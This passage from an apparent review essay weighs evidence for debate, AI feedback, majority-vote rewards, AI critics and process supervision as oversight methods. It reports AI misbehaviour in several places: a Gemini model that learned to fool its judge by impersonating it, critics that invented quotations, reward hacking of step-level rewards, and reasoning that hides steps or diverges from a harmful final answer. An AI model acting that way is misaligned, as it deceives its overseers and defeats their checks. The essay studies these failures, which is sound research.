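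Another reported gain came from a poor first prompt. In an earlier study's text-writing task, only the revision prompt stated some of the requirements clearly. When Huang and colleagues put those requirements in the first prompt, the first response scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

Choi and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with five copies of a model on seven benchmarks. They varied which copies could read which answers and allowed two, three or five rounds. A vote on the first answers averaged 76.9% with Qwen2.5-7B and 72.4% with Llama 3.1 8B. The best form of debate averaged 73.8% and 69.9%, although it used about three times as many responses. Most of voting's lead with Qwen came from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and no form of debate exceeded 84%. At least one of the nine forms of debate did slightly better than voting on five of the seven benchmarks with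 Qwen and on two with Llama, though picking the best of nine after seeing the results favors debate.

They also offer a theoretical explanation. Imagine that each model has an urn of balls, each marked with a possible answer. The model answers by drawing a ball at random, and after reading other answers it adds one ball for each. Suppose three of its five balls carry the right answer, so its belief in that answer, p, is 0.6. It then reads five answers, including its own, and each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of the five new balls carry the right answer. The expected share is now (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), which is still 0.6. In general,

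E[p after the round | everything so far] = p before the round

A process with this property is called a martingale. An individual debate may move a model towards the truth or away from it, but the average does not change. The result requires that the models whose answers a copy reads are, on average, as likely to be right as that copy. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the individual copies stayed nearly flat from round to round.

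This explanation's weak point is its assumption that models count answers and ignore the reasons given for them. A model that could recognise a good argument would give it extra weight, and its belief would move towards the truth. Choi and colleagues estimated how much this might help by using the answer key to stop models from abandoning right answers, which raised Qwen's average to as much as 84%. They then tried versions that need no answer key, in which a model tends to keep or adopt the majority's answer. The best of these reached 76.3%, just below a plain vote.

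Letting models read one another's answers can weaken the final vote, because it makes their answers more alike. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, express this as an effective number of voters, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of answers and ρ is the correlation between them. Five answers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus*, saw a pattern consistent with this on a reasoning benchmark, where adding models slightly improved accuracy but adding debate rounds before the vote slightly reduced it. Their results also improved when each model had to draft an answer before seeing the others'.

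Counting responses is not the only way to make a comparison fair, since some responses are longer than others. Hu and colleagues allowed each method to generate at most 960 tokens, or pieces of words, per question. They compared a single answer, a vote of three, and a debate between two copies followed by a moderator's verdict:

| Model and questions | One answer | Vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
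| Llama 3.1 8B, combining facts | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, combining facts | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, mathematics | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

Debate came first in one case out of four, and even there it had the advantage of using more tokens. On the questions about combining facts, a typical debate used more than 400 tokens and a typical vote fewer than 120. In mathematics, the token limit may have hurt debate, because each debater had only 192 tokens for a first solution while each voter had 320. Ministral's poor voting result in mathematics probably reflects a sampling setting that does not suit arithmetic.

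The most useful finding is that debate helped when Llama's three sampled answers all differed, which would already have warned a user, but brought no net gain when all three agreed. On the 74 questions where the answers all differed, debate was right 35% of the time and voting 16%. On the 127 where they agreed, debate corrected 17 wrong answers and changed 18 right answers to wrong ones.

### Training models for debate

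The models in these comparisons had no special training in how to use another model's reasoning. Liu and colleagues provide that training, and their results are the strongest evidence that multi-agent debate adds something to a vote. Their model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem. The training program picks two of them and prompts the model to consider both and solve the problem again. In the more successful version, one of the two has the most common answer and the other has the second most common. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers at both stages.

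Liu and colleagues tested five copies of Qwen3-8B on four sets of mathematics problems. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the copies averaged 54.2% by voting and 53.6% after a round of debate. After training for debate, they averaged 56.7% by voting and 61.6% after debating. This fits the urn model if the copies can weigh reasons, an ability Liu and colleagues add to the theory as "private critique". They expect the benefit to shrink with each further round, and on most of the problem sets accuracy rose in early rounds and then fell.

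The comparison still gives debate an advantage, because five copies that answer twice produce ten responses, while the vote uses five. A larger vote by the same trained model, with 32 answers on three of the problem sets and four on the other, averaged 65.0%. A vote of ten would show whether the improvement comes from the debate or the extra responses. *MADA-RL* (2026) takes a related approach and rewards critics most for being right where the first models failed. Both methods require an answer key during training. They can teach a model to solve problems that people already know how to check, but supervising work that nobody can check is a different task.

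### What judged debate has shown

Experiments on judged debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed, or with a judge who answers alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier results as mixed. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Khan and colleagues extended this result in 2024 to debates between language models with weaker models as judges, and the judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton also covered tasks without hidden information, such as mathematics and coding, where debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

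The advantage Khan and colleagues reported also shrank when the judge could see the text. Some of the early success may therefore have come from debaters finding the relevant passage, which is useful but differs from helping a judge follow reasoning beyond her ability.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge that can see the whole problem. A strong model solved programming and visual logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Debate raised this score by 7–16 points over consultancy in three of five model pairings and made no clear difference in the other two.

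Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Most of the gain came from accepting fewer wrong solutions, which matters in training because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it. Later exchanges made no measurable difference, so almost all of the benefit came from one independent critique rather than the long chains of argument that give debate its power in theory. The two conditions are a plausible hypothesis rather than a general rule, because they rest on only five pairings.

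Debate has helped human judges more consistently than model judges. Carro and colleagues asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technical subject, such as the history of supersonic airliners, before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They collected 507 judgements across five experiments. In the main comparison, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The improvement is statistically significant, but random guessing would have scored 50%, and the people who read debates started lower than those who read consultancies, so they had more room to improve. An apparent gain on related questions that the debate had not covered could easily be due to chance.

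Voting can be useful for judging debates. Irving and colleagues had suggested using several judges to reduce individual bias, and a weighted vote among human judges in the 2026 experiments raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No such arrangement significantly helped groups of model judges. In panels of similar models, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The reverse was true in diverse panels. Results also varied among single model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance.

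For oversight, a judge's accuracy matters less than whether debaters do better when they argue for the truth. Researchers can measure this advantage as the agent score difference. On subjective questions, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models persuaded judges more often when they defended positions they already favoured. This is encouraging if models' beliefs are usually true. But when judges compared arguments directly, they rated those that went against a model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

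Most of this research studies debates between models that nobody has trained to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of training. The researchers trained a Gemini model on difficult mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini model acting as judge as the reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic.

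In the debate version, the same model also played the critic and earned a reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. The judge's verdicts then agreed with the true answers for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with rewards from an answer key. The accuracy gain is small, but the fact that the judge stayed reliable for longer is direct evidence for the supervision claim. When there is no answer key, developers cannot see when a model starts to fool its judge, so they need a method that keeps working without their intervention.

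The result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every time because its long arguments persuaded the judge. With a weaker judge, even a limited critic invented quotations and made false accusations. Instructions to be honest had no lasting effect once the rewards favoured attacking every solution. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models and methods, training for debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They tested only mathematics and leave sycophancy, deception and tasks without clear answers to future work.

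### How a citation carries the safety label

Du and colleagues wrote that multi-agent debate could "significantly advance the capabilities of LLMs" and did not present it as a safety method. They named judged debate, proposed in 2018, as the most similar earlier work and described it as a way to verify the "accuracy and safety of powerful AI agents". The difference, they explained, is that people assess the debate in the 2018 proposal.

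Other researchers have repeated the comparison but left out the difference. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025), a paper on recommending unexpected items to users, describes judged debate in almost the same words as Du and colleagues in its background section on multi-agent debate. It then credits "these approaches" with better reasoning and factuality through communication between language models. The 2018 experiment involved no language models and measured neither reasoning nor factuality.

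Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026) combine the two lines of research more completely in *ART*. To check a claim, they have a model generate arguments for and against it, and a judge model compares the arguments in pairs. In a section titled "Multi-Agent Debate", they credit Irving and colleagues with the idea of AI debate and write that "recent implementations" improve factual accuracy, citing Du's group and Khan's group together as examples. Khan's group tested debate with a judge weaker than the debaters, but Du's group had no such judge. The judge in *ART* is either the model that wrote the arguments or a stronger one, so the method also lacks the gap in ability that makes oversight difficult.

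A reader who follows these citations could reasonably conclude that researchers have tested a leading proposal for supervising advanced AI and found that it works. Part of the evidence would be an eight-point gain on grade-school mathematics, from an experiment that had no supervisor. The label passes from one paper to the next because the methods share a name. No author needs to have intended to give this impression, and neither passage claims to solve an oversight problem.

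Oversight researchers have begun to separate the two explicitly. Elasky and colleagues distinguish debate before a judge from discussion followed by a majority vote, and Kenton and colleagues do not count other work on debate between language models as scalable oversight.

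## AI feedback: from harmlessness to accuracy

AI feedback consists of ratings, critiques or rewards that a model produces in place of a human. Researchers at Anthropic developed an influential version to make a chatbot less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. Others then used similar procedures to train models to write better summaries, follow instructions and solve mathematics problems. They kept the training steps largely the same but asked the judging model very different questions. Evidence that one kind of AI feedback makes models safer is therefore weak evidence that other kinds do.

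### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) began with a chatbot they had trained by RLHF only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. They wrote a "constitution" of 16 principles about avoiding harm and used it to train a new model in two stages.

In the first stage, the chatbot corrected its own answers. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers prompted it to identify anything harmful or illegal in its answer, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. They then asked for a rewrite, and the chatbot advised against hacking. They ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of about 183,000 prompts, drawing a principle at random each time. Finally, they trained a fresh language model to imitate the revised answers and the chatbot's original answers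 to ordinary requests.

The second stage replaced part of the human feedback in RLHF. The newly trained model generated two answers to each harmful prompt. The researchers gave both answers and a principle to another language model and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer being the less harmful. They used these probabilities to train a preference model (another name for a reward model), then ran reinforcement learning in the usual way.

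People still supplied all 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, while the model supplied all 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness, so the reward combined human and model judgements. People also wrote the principles, the worked examples that showed the model how to apply them, and 42,496 of the harmful prompts.

Crowdworkers tested the models by talking with two at a time and choosing the better response at each turn. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the models trained with AI feedback less harmful than those trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The new models also explained their objections, whereas the older ones often gave stock refusals. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer an explanation to an evasive reply when both were harmless. The older models were trained on labels from an earlier period,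 when workers had often rewarded evasion.

These results support the safety claim, since people judged the answers less harmful. They also give some support to the differential claim, because harmlessness improved a lot without a similar gain in helpfulness. Helpfulness ratings measure general capability only roughly, though. The evidence for the supervision claim is indirect, because crowdworkers could judge these answers themselves. Bai and colleagues write that the approach could extend to more powerful systems if the supervising model's abilities improve as fast as those of the systems it supervises and it stays aligned with people's goals.

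The method also relies on general capability. On 438 test comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, larger models chose the better answer more often, and reasoning before choosing helped them further. But critiques were often inaccurate or overstated even when the revision was less harmful, and large models did about as well without them. A readable critique is therefore poor evidence of why an answer improved. Too much training against the preference model made some answers preachy, or padded them with phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

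Anthropic still uses a constitution in training. The version it announced in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why its Claude models should act in certain ways.

### From less harmful to better

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, kept most of the second stage but also applied it to tasks where harm was not the issue. They gave PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, a Reddit post and two summaries of it, and asked which summary was better. Models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers asked twice with the order reversed and averaged the results. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to train a much smaller version of PaLM 2. They did the same for helpful and harmless conversation, and human evaluators compared the results with models trained on human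 preferences:

| Training | Summaries: preferred to baseline | Helpful conversation: preferred to baseline | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (supervised fine-tuning) | – | – | 64% |
| Human feedback | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| AI feedback | 71% | 63% | 88% |

AI feedback thus worked about as well as human feedback on summarization and helpfulness, and better on harmlessness, at less than a tenth of the labelling cost by the researchers' estimate. The first two results support the performance claim, and the harmlessness result supports the safety claim. The training procedure itself does not determine which claim a result supports.

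Some of the benefit could have come from the larger model passing on its abilities to the smaller one, and Lee and colleagues note that training a reward model on AI labels can be seen as a form of distillation. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because evaluators still preferred the trained model's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time when the labelling model was the same size as the model in training. In another experiment, a model scored conversational answers from 1 to 10 to train a second model that began as an exact copy of it. Evaluators preferred the trained copy to the baseline 66% of the time. Apparently, a model can recognise a better answer more reliably than it can produce one.

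The small labelling model agreed with human preferences on summaries only 63% of the time, versus 78% for the large one. Training can tolerate many wrong labels, but a consistent bias is more dangerous. Lee and colleagues warn that training may amplify a labelling model's biases, and recommend that trained human experts set the standard in fields such as medicine and law.

### Models that reward themselves

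In the experiments above, the judge stayed the same throughout training. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) let the judge change along with the model. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers, selected so that the grades agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded them out of five for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The researchers trained it to prefer its highest-graded answer to its lowest, then repeated the process with the new model as both writer and judge.

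After two rounds of this training, GPT-4 chose the model's answers over GPT-4 Turbo's 20.4% of the time, up from 9.9%. The model also judged answers slightly better, agreeing with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%. But its answers more than doubled in average length, which may have raised its win rate, and it improved little in mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge.

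They call this procedure "self-alignment", which fits the definition of alignment as doing what users ask, but the results support only the performance claim. None of the five grading criteria concerns harm or honesty, and the researchers leave safety evaluation to future work. They suggest that a model that becomes a better judge might also catch more difficult safety problems, but a three-point gain in agreement about general quality is little evidence for that.

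### Agreement as a reward

Self-consistency, which keeps the most common of several answers, can also supply a reward. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each problem from a model and treated the most common one as correct. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched and 0 if it didn't, and reinforcement learning made matching answers more likely. The method doesn't need known solutions, so the researchers could train the model on the test problems.

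Training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on a broader set of mathematics problems. A single answer from the trained model was more accurate than a majority vote of the original model's answers. These large gains support the performance claim, but the experiments measured no safety property.

This works even on hard problems, where the most common answer is usually wrong, because a reward can be correct even when the majority answer is not. At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied widely, so most of them didn't match the wrong majority answer and correctly received no reward, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit".

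That explanation is incomplete. Suppose that out of 64 answers, ten share the same mistake, four are right and the other 50 are wrong in various ways. Those 50 correctly receive 0, so 78% of the rewards are accurate. But all ten positive rewards go to the shared mistake, and the four right answers get nothing. On this problem, training would encourage the mistake.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a better explanation. Each training step combines many problems into one parameter update, and a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. If the wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out, while the correct ones reinforce one another. In five models, the average update from majority labels pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within measurement error.

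The pattern of errors mattered more than their number. Reversing up to 30% of the rewards at random did not change the direction of training, but reversing the same proportion by a single rule, which penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, destroyed it. Wilson and colleagues therefore expect majority rewards to fail when a model makes the same kind of mistake on many problems. Even without such errors, the equivalence holds only for individual updates, and a model trained on true answers still finished ahead.

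### How training reinforces a shared error

Suppose a model is asked how many years passed between 1 January 5 BC and 1 January AD 5. The answer is nine, because there was no year zero, but the model answers "ten" 60% of the time, "nine" 30% of the time and something else otherwise. With 64 samples, "ten" will almost always win the vote, so every answer of "ten" earns a reward.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate what happens next. If p is the majority answer's share and training runs to completion against this reward, with the same penalty β for drifting as in RLHF, the new share is

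p_new = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, the share of "ten" rises to 1.63/(1.63 + 0.4), or 80%. Repeating the process from each newly trained model gives:

| Round | "Ten" (wrong) | "Nine" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 80% | 15% |
| 2 | 92% | 6% |
| 3 | 97% | 2% |

Real training takes smaller steps and mixes in other problems, but it tends to move in the same direction if the error is common enough. The average reward equals the share of answers that match the majority, so a developer who watched only the reward would see it climb from 0.60 to 0.97 as accuracy fell from 30% to 2%. If "nine" had been the most common answer at the start, accuracy would have risen to 97% by the same calculation. The reward would be the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

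He et al., including several of the method's inventors, observed this divergence when they trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority rewards matched or beat rewards based on true answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Training on 128 problems or fewer avoided the collapse, apparently because it changed the model less overall. Training on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong even improved scores on other tests, which fits the finding that unrelated errors do little damage.

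The damage is hard to undo on individual questions. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as settled once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the sets they kept training, none of the 1,792 settled questions changed its leading answer. When two answers start with nearly equal probabilities, chance in the first few samples can decide which one wins. A model's eventual confidence may therefore reflect early luck as well as prior knowledge.

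Researchers have tried several remedies. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) tests a bonus for rare answers, which kept more correct answers among the model's samples but made the model less accurate when it gave only one answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes other methods that filter out uncertain majorities or intervene when correct answers start to disappear. It notes that these methods still base the reward on the model's own answers, so they reduce the risk of reinforcing an error but don't provide an independent check.

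### When feedback adds information

Agreement shows which answer a model favours, but a separate check can show that this answer is wrong. Checking is most useful when an answer is harder to find than to verify. In the Countdown puzzle, where players combine given numbers to reach a target, finding a solution may take many attempts, but checking one takes only a little arithmetic. In a study by He and colleagues, models checked their own Countdown solutions and the verdicts served as rewards. One model improved from just over 60% to over 80%, without the collapse seen with other self-generated rewards. Another briefly learned to exploit its own checking but recovered. A model can therefore give itself useful feedback if checking uses an ability that its first answer did not.

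Outside tools provide a more independent check. A short program that counted the years would return nine however often the model said ten. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives answers that a tool has verified more weight in the vote. It also reports that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder, so the check matters most on the hardest problems.

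A judge can also have information that the model in training lacks, such as a reference solution or the greater knowledge of a larger model. Without this advantage, a model reviewing its own answer may repeat it or, as in the self-correction experiments by Huang and colleagues, make it worse.

These conditions distinguish feedback that can correct a model from feedback that only makes it more consistent, but they do not distinguish safety gains from capability gains. For example, a tool that verifies mathematics makes a model better at mathematics, and that improvement by itself supports only the performance claim.

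### Critics that help people

Some researchers have designed AI feedback for a person to read. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports that when a model suggested criticisms of answers, people found more flaws in them and rated them lower. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic, CriticGPT, on code written by ChatGPT. They distinguish this work from self-correction because it aims to improve a human judge's assessment of an answer, not the answer itself.

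To train its critic model, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The same contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, already knowing which bugs a good critique should find. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used reinforcement learning to train the critic to produce highly rated critiques. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because raters agreed less often about which critiques were good.

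CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per example. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. Contractors who started from its critique wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer false or trivial problems than CriticGPT did by itself.

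These results support the performance claim, because the critic is better at finding bugs. They also come closer to supporting the supervision claim than any result on majority rewards, because they show that people review a model's work more thoroughly when they have help. They do not establish a safety or differential claim. McAleese and colleagues note that attackers could use strong bug detection to find weaknesses in software, although they did not think CriticGPT was good enough to change the balance between attack and defence.

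### Accurate critics as an oversight tool

The best argument for counting this work as safety research is that people cannot check enough of what models produce. A company may need judgements on millions of answers, many long or outside the reviewers' expertise. If human reviewers miss errors, training rewards those errors. On this view, an accurate AI critic is an oversight tool, and safety depends on its accuracy.

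Human reviewers missed problems in OpenAI's own training data. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a reviewer had rated "flawless" and asked people to re-examine those where it reported a problem. They agreed that 24% of these answers deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. Part of this difference comes from the critic choosing which answers to re-examine, but that selection is also useful for oversight because reviewers' time is limited.

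To support the argument fully, researchers would have to show that critics make people's final verdicts more accurate, counting both the real errors people catch and the false alarms they accept. They would also have to show that these better verdicts produce a better model. McAleese and colleagues describe the ideal experiment, which would train one model with critic-assisted reviewers and another without, then compare the code the two models write. They considered it too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They also explain that this assumption could fail because critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones that training then reinforces.

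Part of this evidence comes from the debate-training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic kept the judge's verdicts accurate for longer during training. But the judge was a model, and the task was mathematics with known answers.

Researchers also need evidence that a critic catches the errors that the model it supervises is most likely to make. Two models with similar training may miss the same errors, and a model that has learned to deceive its reviewers may make mistakes unlike the bugs a contractor would insert. An average accuracy score can hide both problems. A more informative test would collect errors that the supervised model makes confidently, confirm them with an outside check, and measure how often the critic approves them.

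## Rewarding reasoning steps and copying reasoning

Critics and judges usually assess a finished answer, but two other methods target the reasoning that leads to it. Process supervision rewards each step of a model's reasoning instead of only its final answer. Reasoning distillation trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger model, or by the same model given more computation. Alignment researchers hoped that methods like these would keep capable models close to reasoning that people approve of. Both have made models much better at mathematics, and the best-known experiments measured that improvement.

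### Scoring each step

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, but the same method incorrectly turns 13/35 into 1/5. Outcome supervision rewards only the final answer, so it would reinforce the faulty method in the first case, while process supervision would penalize the crossing-out because it evaluates each step.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods at OpenAI. They fine-tuned the base version of GPT-4 to write solutions one step per line, and gave it problems from MATH, a set of competition problems with known answers. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using "neutral" for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. They could see the correct final answer but no worked solution, and for most of the project they stopped at the first mistake.

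The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A reward model learns little from obvious errors, so the researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that the latest reward model had scored highly despite their wrong answers. In a simulation with smaller models, this way of choosing solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

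The researchers trained another copy of GPT-4 to predict the label at the end of each step. To score a whole solution, this step-level reward model multiplies its estimates of the probability that each step is correct:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose it gives the four steps of one solution probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.96. The score is their product, 0.90. A second solution with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.30 and 0.99 scores only 0.29 because of one doubtful step. Multiplying also penalises length, so twenty steps at 0.95 each score 0.36, even if all of them are sound.

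For the main test, the fine-tuned GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The step-level reward model, an outcome-level reward model and a majority vote then each picked an answer to each problem. The outcome-level model had learned from 100 random solutions per problem to predict whether the final answer was right. The researchers repeated the comparison with 100 solutions per question on 234 questions from science and mathematics exams too recent to have been in GPT-4's training data.

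| Method of choosing | MATH problems solved | Recent exam questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Step-level reward model | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| Outcome-level reward model | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |

On MATH, the step-level model solved 29 more problems than the outcome-level model. The two were trained on different sets of solutions, so the researchers also compared smaller reward models trained on identical solutions and differing only in the kind of label, with the large step-level model replacing the human labellers. Step labels produced better reward models than outcome labels at every amount of data. Outcome labels from the large model also worked better than automatic checks of the final answer, probably because the checks accept solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

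### What the negative alignment tax compared

These results are strong evidence for the performance claim in mathematics, but Lightman and colleagues also make a safety claim. They argue that process supervision encourages a model to follow reasoning that people endorse, which should make the reasoning easier to read. It also relies less on outcomes, which are an imperfect proxy for good behaviour that a model could learn to exploit. They call the method "inherently safer" and, since it also performed better, conclude that its alignment tax is negative, which could lead more developers to adopt it. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), qualifies the claim of a negative tax with "at least in the math domain".

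The experiment tested only the performance half of this claim, by counting how many of the chosen solutions had the right final answer. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the same model wrote every candidate solution and the reward models only chose among them. Because no model learned to reason from step rewards, the experiment did not test the announcement's claim that process supervision teaches a model to reason in ways that people approve of. The main results do not show whether the chosen solutions contained fewer flawed steps or were easier for people to follow. The experiment also could not show whether a model trained on step rewards would be less likely to exploit them.

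It is also still unclear whether process supervision would let people oversee systems more capable than themselves. It might, if people can check each small step of a solution that they could not have produced. But the labellers in this study knew the right answers, and the researchers used an answer key to decide which solutions to show them. Neither would be possible for a problem that nobody has solved.

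In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school mathematics and found similar rates of wrong final answers. According to Lightman and colleagues, process supervision nevertheless reduced the incorrect reasoning behind right answers. This is some of the better evidence for the safety argument, because the property that argument is about changed without a matching gain in final accuracy. Its relevance to safety still depends on whether sound reasoning in arithmetic carries over to situations where a model could gain from misleading people.

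Later papers have cited the larger gain both as a capability gain and as alignment progress. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists process supervision among techniques for making a model more capable after its initial training, and puts the gain over outcome supervision at about 8% (78.2 is 8% higher than 72.4). *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which presents a dataset for oversight research, cites the 78% score as a sign that feedback on steps can guide models to "more faithful reasoning". In their 2024 study of safety benchmarks, Ren, Basart and colleagues complained that "scalable oversight" had come to mean better mathematics.

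### What DeepSeek-R1 rewarded

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 mainly on final answers. It describes the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), starting with an experimental version called R1-Zero. For each question in mathematics, programming or logic, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the code against tests, and gave a reward of 1 for success. Another reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between markers. The training then compared each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

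advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four of 16 properly formatted answers are right, the mean reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces rare successes more strongly. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so a solution that succeeds through two errors that cancel out gets as much credit as a sound one.

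R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, which it lists among its unsuccessful attempts. It found it hard to define a step outside mathematics and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. Labels from models were unsatisfactory, and labels from people were too expensive at scale. A learned step-level reward also led to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score highly without doing the task well.

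This is consistent with the OpenAI result. DeepSeek agrees that step-level reward models are good at ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues used theirs. Training is a harder test because the model being trained keeps adapting to the reward model's mistakes, as the Gemini model did when it learned to fool its judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. DeepSeek cautions that its failure does not prove step rewards cannot work.

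DeepSeek did reward one aspect of readability. R1-Zero had switched between English and Chinese within a single piece of reasoning, so for R1 the company added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance, which means this form of readability had a small alignment tax. Using one language is a much weaker requirement than following steps that people endorse, so the result provides little evidence about the tax on process supervision as a whole.

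Step-level reward models have become less dependent on people. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) replaces human step labels with automatic ones. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a step checker using only labels for whole solutions. The 4-billion-parameter checker scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, ahead of a specialised 72-billion-parameter reward model. These are useful advances in checking, but OpenAI's alignment argument relied on humans endorsing each step, and a checker trained on final answers learns from no human judgements of steps.

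### Whether written reasoning reflects the computation

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A model might recall the answer to a well-known problem and then write a derivation that played no part in finding it. Every step could be correct and easy to read, so a step-level reward model would give the derivation the highest score. Process supervision assesses the text, so it can make the text more correct without making it more faithful. In the worst case, a model that loses reward for suspicious reasoning could learn to omit the suspicious parts.

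A model's reasoning and its answer can diverge. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes cases where R1 concludes in its reasoning that it should refuse a harmful request, then gives a harmful answer anyway. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the reasoning may also contain unsafe material that does not appear in the final answer.

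In DeepSeek's own tests, this second difference was large on one of six public benchmarks. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, R1 without an external filter scored 58.0 for safety when evaluators saw only its answers, and 35.0 when they also saw its reasoning. Many of R1's failures on HarmBench involved copyright, such as requests for song lyrics, so part of the gap may come from drafts of protected text in the reasoning. On the other five, hiding the reasoning changed the score by at most slightly more than one point.

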